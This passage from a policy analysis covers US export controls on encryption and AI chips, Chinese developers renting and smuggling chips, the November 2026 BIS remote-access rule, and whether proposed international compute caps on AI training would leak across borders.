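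The FBI told the National Research Council that the export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products inside the United States. The agency wanted wiretaps to keep working, so it had a reason to value the policy. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls and worked for Sun, which the rules affected, yet they also write that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. For most of that time, though, few businesses wanted encryption, so the controls had little to suppress.

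Weak demand also makes it hard to tell how much export controls reduced the use of encryption in the 1990s. Few Americans used encryption even where they could legally buy it, and the National Research Council thought the export controls and a lack of concern about security were probably both responsible. Comparing American users with foreign ones would not separate the two causes, because the controls had also weakened the products sold in America. The browser evidence shows that the rules delayed strong encryption in popular software, roughly from the mid-1990s until 2000, but not how many more messages people would have encrypted without them.

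The National Research Council found the controls reasonably effective for encryption hardware, which companies have to manufacture and ship, as they do AI chips. Software was harder to contain because anyone could copy it perfectly at almost no cost. The council concluded that controls could slow the spread of products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge".

Whether the delay was worthwhile depends partly on intelligence that remains secret. Major powers already used their own encryption, which American agencies could not break. But the delay probably did help the NSA, because unencrypted commercial traffic was easier to collect, and even weak encryption would have made it harder to sort through in bulk. Some of the harm fell on American companies. One multinational told the National Research Council that intruders had copied computer files from its customer support office in China.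 Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site.

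## How did Chinese AI developers use chips they were not allowed to buy?

Chinese AI developers rented the chips they could not buy. US export controls restricted who could receive an advanced chip but not who could use one over a network, so a Chinese company could lawfully lease chips in Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan or the United States. Smugglers also took chips into China, in numbers nobody has measured well. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a licence when data centres abroad provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

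Export controls restrained hardware better than software in the encryption case. AI chips are hardware, but a developer can train a model on a chip without possessing it.

### What the chip controls cover

The controls of October 2022 limited chip performance. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, responded by making versions for China that stayed just under the limits and were therefore legal. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that complied with the new limits.

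The rewritten limits use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models from 2022 onwards, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The limit for a data-centre chip is 4,800, although some weaker chips also need a licence.

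Nvidia designs its chips in California, but most are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. American law still applies to them under the foreign direct product rule, which covers products made abroad if they, or the essential equipment in the plant that made them, are the direct result of certain American technology or software. Nearly every factory that can make advanced chips depends on American tools or design software. When BIS restricted two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries under a version of this rule, foreign factories needed an American licence to send them chips, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

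A chip made in Taiwan and sold to a Malaysian company stays under American law after it reaches Malaysia, and so does a later resale. Because the law applies to the chip itself, the United States can claim authority over foreign companies that have no other link to the country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security loosened some controls in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials consider some chip exports to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal as before. They still presumed refusal when the buyer was a Chinese-owned company outside China.

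### Why renting was not an export

A cloud customer sends data to somebody else's computer and gets results back. The customer receives neither the chip nor any controlled technology, so nothing has been exported.

BIS took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinion predates the chip controls by more than a decade but applied to them once they existed. Similarly, a foreign student may operate a controlled machine in an American laboratory but may not see its design documents.

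In 2025, a Malaysian company could generally buy 1,000 advanced chips without an American licence and lease them to a developer in Shanghai, which needed no licence to use them. If the developer's own Malaysian subsidiary had bought the same chips for the same building, the seller would have needed a licence.

In May 2025, however, BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a customer would use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Most commercial developers could rent chips without falling under this warning, at least as far as their suppliers knew.

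### The documented scale

The public evidence on renting comes mainly from newspaper investigations. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and other Chinese companies were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, typically leasing space and chips from foreign owners. Its sources said training abroad had risen steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20 chip.

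The Wall Street Journal traced a smaller deal that same month. An Indonesian telecommunications company had bought 32 server racks containing 2,304 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for about $100 million. Its customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that planned to use the chips for AI in finance and medical research. Lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement complied with the rules.

The largest single deal on record is in Japan. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, had gained access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips belonging to a Japanese company, Datasection, under contracts worth more than $1.2 billion.

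Chinese developers also rented chips inside the United States. In August 2024 Reuters found public tender documents showing that at least 11 Chinese organisations, some of them state-linked, had sought restricted American technology or AI services through cloud providers. The documented purchases were small compared with the deals in Asia.

These reports show that large Chinese companies rented advanced chips, but not how many they rented in total or how much of the renting the controls caused. The increase after April 2025 suggests that the restrictions mattered, but Chinese companies would have rented some computing power abroad anyway to serve foreign customers quickly. Chinese law also limits how much computing they move abroad, because companies cannot freely send personal data out of the country and so tend to do training that uses it in China.

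A leakage rate would need a count of the chips Chinese developers would have bought without the controls, and nobody has a reliable one.

### Smuggling and purchases through affiliates

Smuggling means physically moving controlled chips to China, or to a forbidden buyer, without the required licence. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, about 60 times the number that INF Tech rented in Indonesia. The range is wide because they relied on indirect evidence such as news reports and online listings. Court cases offer firmer evidence of smaller amounts. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia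 chips that they had exported or tried to export.

An affiliate purchase happens when a Chinese company buys chips through a subsidiary or related company abroad. American law has required a licence for these purchases since November 17, 2023, if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The best evidence of a problem is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to repeat the requirement in 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, explains that an early 2025 rule had moved part of the requirement into a different section of the regulations, and that BIS then stopped enforcing that rule's new provisions. Companies asked whether the older requirement still applied, and BIS replied that it did. It also told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had, until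 further notice. The guidance does not give the number of chips that Chinese affiliates bought while companies were unsure of the rule.

Investigators can find it hard to tell renting from smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, which can be lawful. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, though this is unproven. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. A customer contract can prove that a company rented chips, but investigators need an inspection to confirm that the chips are still in the data centre.

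### Repairs that stalled

The US government tried to close parts of the gap several times before it regulated renting directly:

| Date | Measure | Effect on renting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Would have limited how many chips most countries could import | BIS abandoned it in May 2025 |
| September 2025 | Affiliates rule | None; it covered subsidiaries of listed companies | BIS suspended it for a year from November 2025 |
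| January 2026 | Remote Access Security Act | Would let BIS control remote access itself | Passed the House only |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Requires licences for large-scale service to Chinese companies by data centres abroad | In force |

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with generous exceptions for about 18 close partners and caps for most other countries. The rule would have reduced renting indirectly, by limiting how many chips were available to lease in Malaysia or Indonesia. The caps did not apply to Japan, where Tencent rented its chips.

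The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also contained a foreign direct product rule for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This addressed a weakness in any control on renting chips, since a developer can train a model abroad and copy the weights home. The licence requirement applied only to the largest models whose developers kept the weights secret.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule and until January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration announced a few days before the first deadline that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had objected to it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

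BIS's Entity List had restricted only the companies it named, so a listed company could trade through an unlisted subsidiary. The affiliates rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. China responded with wider controls on rare earth minerals, which many industries need. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce, both governments suspended their measures, and the American suspension was due to run until November 9, 2026. Even without the suspension, the rule would have done little about the renting reported in the press, because neither Alibaba nor ByteDance was on the Entity List when the rule came out.

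Congress could give BIS clear authority over renting. The Remote Access Security Act, which New York Republican Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the main export law. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. The bill would not itself ban renting, because BIS would still have to write the rules.

By mid-November 2026 the Senate had not passed the bill. ABC News reports that senators were pursuing other proposals, including tracking chips after sale, letting Congress review licences for sales to China, and pressing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

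### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its own remedy, a rule on remote access, on November 16, 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release, attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual. The rule took effect when it was published on November 19, although some reports described it as effective at once. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it, which they can do until January 19, 2027.

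The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has a central provision that requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre providing "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Officials will review applications case by case, with no stated presumption for or against approval. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order.

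Under the rule, BIS controls chips according to what their owner will do with them, even if the chips are already abroad. It does not redefine renting as an export. In American export law, a "transfer" includes a change in an item's end use within a foreign country. A Malaysian data centre that bought chips to serve European customers therefore needs a licence if it later starts serving a Chinese developer on a large scale. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale.

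A data centre reaches the threshold when it gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. INF Tech's newer Blackwell chips have a TPP of about 40,000 each, so its 2,304 chips exceed the threshold nearly eightfold. Tencent's reported access in Japan is many times larger still. The rule covers these arrangements if they continue.

The threshold is low compared with what the largest developers use, but it still allows serious work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which have about the same TPP as H100s. The training used 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days, and would take about five months on 760 such chips. Chinese developers now train much larger models, so the threshold should constrain the leading companies more than small ones.

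#### Customer checks and exemptions

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether anyone from the countries concerned directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator cannot satisfy it by selling to a reseller. Several data centres count as one if their owner has networked them to work as a unified whole. Depending on how BIS interprets that phrase, an operator with several sites may be able to avoid the threshold by keeping them separate.

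Data centres that were providing this much computing power before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deals contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion therefore have reason to worry about past contracts as well as current ones.

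One exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal for ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommending videos. Chips that run a recommender can often also train language models, so a data centre needs a way to check how its customer uses them.

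The second main provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The rule cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia that rents chips to a Chinese developer above the threshold still falls under the remote access provision.

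BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in the same document, including its controls on model weights. A Chinese company that trains a model abroad, either with a licence or below the threshold, can therefore take the finished model home without a separate licence under those controls.

#### What the rule leaves out

The new restrictions apply to "overseas data centers", so they do not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese company could still rent those chips from an American cloud provider. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap, since the bill concerns access to an item wherever the item is. However, the American government can oversee a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, so this route may be less attractive to a company that wants to avoid attention.

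The headquarters test covers a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, but it might not cover a developer that genuinely moved its headquarters out of China. The required checks on ownership and control should reveal some of these cases, but they don't settle whether a licence is needed.

Enforcement will depend heavily on foreign operators. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. This puts pressure on governments as well as companies, unlike the American rules on virus research.

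### First reactions

China objected immediately. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the measure "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to state news agency Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. That threat carries some weight because the United States suspended the affiliates rule after China restricted rare earths.

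Singapore's government was still studying the details of the new US rules on AI chip exports when Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, described the possible damage to the region's data centre boom. A spokesperson said that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to "circumvent or violate the laws of other countries" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

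Malaysia has more at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on November 18 to comply with the US rules. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties, as The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports.

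Less than two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a harder line, accepting the rule for American companies but rejecting limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). That position conflicts with the rule, because the licence requirement applies to the chip, whoever owns the data centre. The five-country requirement is most lenient towards American companies in Malaysia.

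A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. It is too early to judge the rule by its results because existing data centres have until February to apply for licences and BIS has no record of decisions under it.

### Should the United States have closed the gap?

One argument for allowing Chinese companies to rent chips is that a cloud provider knows who its customer is and how much computing power the customer uses, and it can end the service. Once a chip is in China, American officials have neither this information nor a way to cut off its use. Egan and Heim made a similar argument in a 2023 proposal for customer checks at cloud providers, noting that digital access can be controlled more precisely than chip sales and suspended at any time.

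The argument is stronger for supervised renting than for the system that existed before November 2026. Foreign data centres had no general duty to tell the US government about their Chinese customers, so much of the possible intelligence never reached it. Case-by-case licensing could preserve the benefit if BIS approves some rentals with reporting requirements. The power to cut off a customer also has limited value after training, because the developer can quickly copy the model to China.

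Lost sales are a second objection. Nvidia earns money when a Malaysian or Japanese company buys its chips to lease to Chinese developers, and Jensen Huang opposed tighter restrictions throughout his time running the company. The cost to Nvidia is small if other customers want every advanced chip it can produce, but it would grow if supply caught up with demand. Data centre owners are more exposed, since a building in Johor with a Chinese tenant can't move to where other customers are.

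Restrictions may also push Chinese developers towards chips made by Huawei and other domestic companies, giving those companies revenue and experience that help them improve. Something similar happened with encryption, when German banks bought from a local company because American browsers were weaker. But China's government was already encouraging its companies to buy domestic chips in 2025, when it discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, which Washington had just allowed again. Renting Nvidia chips abroad reduced the pressure to switch, so ending this probably increases demand for Chinese chips. How much that helps Chinese chipmakers depends on how many chips they can make, which separate American controls on manufacturing equipment are meant to limit. The effect could take years to appear, so it is a better reason to expect the rule to become less valuable over time than to expect it to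 fail soon.

Host countries have the most immediate complaint. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects relying on Chinese demand are now at risk. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects demand for AI computing to fall in both existing and new data centres across Southeast Asia, according to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). These countries did not write the American controls and get little security benefit from enforcing them.

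The US government replies that a country can't expect to buy restricted technology on easy terms while letting others use it to get around the restriction. That is a reasonable condition for a seller to set, and it gives Malaysia a strong incentive to cooperate as long as the best chips remain subject to American law. The Malaysian government was already considering a law to supervise data centres and advanced chips before the rule came out. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese clients now needs American permission to buy the same chips that an American competitor can import after filing reports. Cooperation will therefore be harder to sustain if American officials refuse or delay licences for ordinary local customers.

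## Would limits on AI research leak in the same way?

Limits on AI research would leak, but some parts of the work would move abroad much sooner than others. Knowledge and finished models cross borders almost as easily as encryption software did. The largest data centres, like steelworks, are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. A limit on computing power would probably hold well at first, then weaken as researchers learned to do more with fewer chips. No government appears to have capped the size of a training run yet, so the evidence comes from rules on sales, investment and exports.

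### What people have proposed

Most proposals measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

The most detailed recent text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's premise, stated in its *Summary* (2026), is that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty measures chips in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's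 H100 chip.

| Activity | Limit | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report it first, use only approved methods, and need consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping linked chips outside declared sites | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Banned |

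These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

Their draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored sites, and better AI chips, but not work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone else do it. The drafters deliberately made these rules broad, partly to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third.

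American proposals are less specific. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. His November sequel set out five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A Senate bill from Bernie Sanders goes further and would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

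White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers backed Amodei's September call but that policymakers were divided. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

### Compute

The chip controls are the direct precedent for limits on AI research. Chinese developers rented computing power abroad on chips they could not buy, and smugglers also moved chips into China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips were smuggled through Malaysia.

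A very large training run is harder to relocate. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The chips also come from few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

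An American developer could not easily move its largest runs to China, even if China welcomed it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Gulf is a likelier destination. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi. But that site depends on American chips, so the US government would keep some control over it.

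Small leaks could still matter because the industry makes so many chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If one in a thousand went missing, the thief would have about as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. At the speed DeepSeek reported, that cluster would pass the draft treaty's 10²⁴ ceiling in about 19 days.

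#### Training spread over several sites

A developer might also avoid detection by splitting a training run across many small sites. Normally the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Instead, each site can train its own copy of the model for perhaps a hundred steps. The sites then exchange compressed records of their changes, average them and continue. This cuts the traffic a hundredfold or more.

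Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is six times the level at which the draft treaty would require inspectors, but about a seventeenth of the level at which it would ban the run.

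Under the draft, chips that work together over a network count as one cluster, so such a project would need to declare them, but inspectors would still have to find them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP on assumptions they call optimistic, and more than six at DeepSeek's reported speed. Eighty hidden groups of 16 would take about a month if they lost no efficiency by being apart, though in practice they would lose some. Their 1,280 chips would cost about $40 million at 2025 prices, a small sum for a government, but the organisers would need to buy them without anybody noticing a pattern.

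### People

Researchers can move with a visa and a plane ticket, and often they need not move at all, because they can write code for a computer in another country. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. Their draft would let officials interview these people and keep track of where they work.

The nearest precedent is Martin Cline's forbidden gene experiment, which he took to hospitals in Israel and Italy. He needed only willing colleagues and two patients. An AI researcher who wants to train a leading model needs a data centre, so researchers who move abroad cause little leakage unless chips are available there. A researcher trying to invent a more efficient method needs far less computing and is harder to restrict.

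Rules that bind people directly have had some effect in the chip industry. In October 2022, the US government barred Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, and American equipment companies quickly withdrew staff from Chinese factories. China has tried to keep its experts from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Companies move too, as when Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, relocated its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 after taking American investment.

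Control over people will matter less as AI does more of the research, because computing power will replace some of the scientists. A rule on training does not cover that computing power, because it runs models that are already trained. Scher and colleagues accepted this weakness in 2025 because they thought existing models could not substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once models could speed up AI development, governments would have to control their use as well as their training. Amodei's proposed speed limit addresses the same problem, which has become more pressing since the 2025 draft appeared.

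### Knowledge

An improvement in training methods can leave the country as a few pages of text, much as encryption methods did. The best example is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which nearly all current language models use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

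The leading American developers already slow the spread of knowledge for commercial reasons by no longer publishing most details of how they train their best models. Some Chinese developers publish much more. DeepSeek, for example, released its V3 and R1 models with public papers describing its methods.

A government that wanted to ban such publications would face the objection American judges raised in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, that requiring a licence to publish restrains speech. Scher and colleagues point to a harsher precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about making nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Whether that is constitutional also remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the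 Supreme Court could rule.

Secrecy was also easier for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs scarce material that few people possess, while many more people can test an idea about AI on rented chips. The MIRI treaty proposal argues that research restrictions would work mainly through ordinary incentives, because most researchers want to keep a lawful job. This is plausible for a field that depends on employers and conferences, and the German stem cell law suggests that even an unclear threat of prosecution deters people. These incentives wouldn't restrain scientists whose own government wanted the work done.

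### Model weights

Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them indefinitely and, with enough chips, run the model. The best comparison is an embryonic stem cell line, which laboratories can share once someone has derived it. Weights are even easier to share because, unlike cell lines, they don't need skilled care.

A restriction on training therefore does nothing about models that developers have already released. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using these models, so their draft limits only large-scale further training. Restricting new releases would take away much of the public's access to strong models, but the secrecy would have to last. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less. Their developers closed the gap this far by training smaller models,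 without stealing anything.

### Money

Money crosses borders easily, but that matters less when the amounts are large. Private and state money could replace federal stem cell grants because the sums were modest. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, and few investors or governments could replace funding of that size.

Conditions on public funding, the main American tool for limiting risky virus experiments, would do little to limit AI research because private companies pay for the largest projects. A government would have to restrict private investment instead, as the United States has done for Chinese AI.

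### How a fixed threshold wears down

A compute threshold limits the amount of calculation, but the danger depends on what the resulting model can do. As methods improve, developers need less calculation for the same ability. If they become *g* times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take

10²⁴ ÷ *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of *g* = 3. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, argues for a much higher figure for developers who are reproducing an ability that someone else has already shown. One critic of the post thought 60 too high but agreed that 3 was too low, partly because followers can train on the output of stronger models. The table adds a middle value for comparison.

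| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 10²² | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 |

The last column matters because nobody would monitor runs below 10²² FLOP. At the slowest rate, it would take about four years before an unmonitored run could match one the treaty now bans. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years, and would eventually cover ordinary computers. The drafters give this as their main reason for restricting research, since a ban that worked would bring *g* close to 1.

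Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. This more dramatic number often comes up in this argument, but it measures the cost of running a model, which training thresholds don't limit. In January 2025 a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another did it for 0.04 cents. The fall also reflects cheaper hardware and competition. It is about 75-fold a year when models first reach a level of performance, and less than fivefold a year two years later.

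It would be wrong, then, to use 13 as *g* in the formula. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the price decline that range from threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The falling price still matters to leakage, because a rule that keeps all but the richest buyers from running a dangerous model will stop fewer people each year, and someone who obtains a copy of the weights or trains an efficient substitute will need less equipment to use it.

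### Rules that already act across borders

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

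Because the Act applies based on where customers are, it should cause little relocation, but a company can keep its product out of Europe. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, excludes users based in the EU. The research continued, but Europeans lost the right to use the models. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it doesn't cover a company that trains a model purely for its own research and offers it to nobody in Europe.

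Since January 2025, US Treasury Department rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological data. Americans must report investments in companies that use more than 10²³ FLOP. They must also stop foreign companies they control from making forbidden investments. This closes a gap that the American rules on chip staff left open for foreign subsidiaries.

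Chinese developers have other sources of money besides American investors. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work. The Treasury rules also exempt shares that trade on a stock exchange, and two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed theirs in Hong Kong in January 2026. The rules probably deny Chinese start-ups some of the expertise and contacts that American investors bring, which was part of their purpose, but nobody has shown that the rules have slowed the development of any Chinese model.

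China's draft controls of October 16, 2026 work in the opposite direction, by limiting what leaves the country. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence for restricted technologies and could not export prohibited ones. The prohibited items include core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve national defence.

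Beijing's draft would cover installing a restricted model on computers abroad, but it would not cover foreigners' use of the model through an app, a website or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The United States similarly restricted exports of chips but not remote use of them until November 2026, when it began to regulate large-scale renting.

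China's proposed controls would exempt technology that developers have already made public in papers or open-source releases, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. This leaves open the main route by which Chinese AI reaches other countries, since many Chinese developers publish their weights, but licensing would give the government a chance to stop a particular release. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. Exporters must register some transfers in advance until the final list takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

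None of these rules limits research as such. A company could comply with all of them while training an enormous model at home, with its own country's money, for its own use.

### Would a national limit only help rivals?

Many people who want AI development to slow accept that one country cannot do much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next country caught up. josefely (2026) also argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that slowing alone fails. Each government may prefer that everyone slows, but it fears being the only one to do so. Even Amodei warned in the September essay that declining to build AI may put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

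This argument combines two effects. Chinese companies would continue to develop AI whatever Washington did, and they might progress faster if American researchers, investors or customers moved to them. Only that extra progress is leakage. Suppose the United States permanently halts AI development when its nearest rival is six months behind. Without leakage, the world's best model would stop improving for six months, until the rival caught up. If American talent helped the rival catch up in four months, leakage would have shortened the pause by two months.

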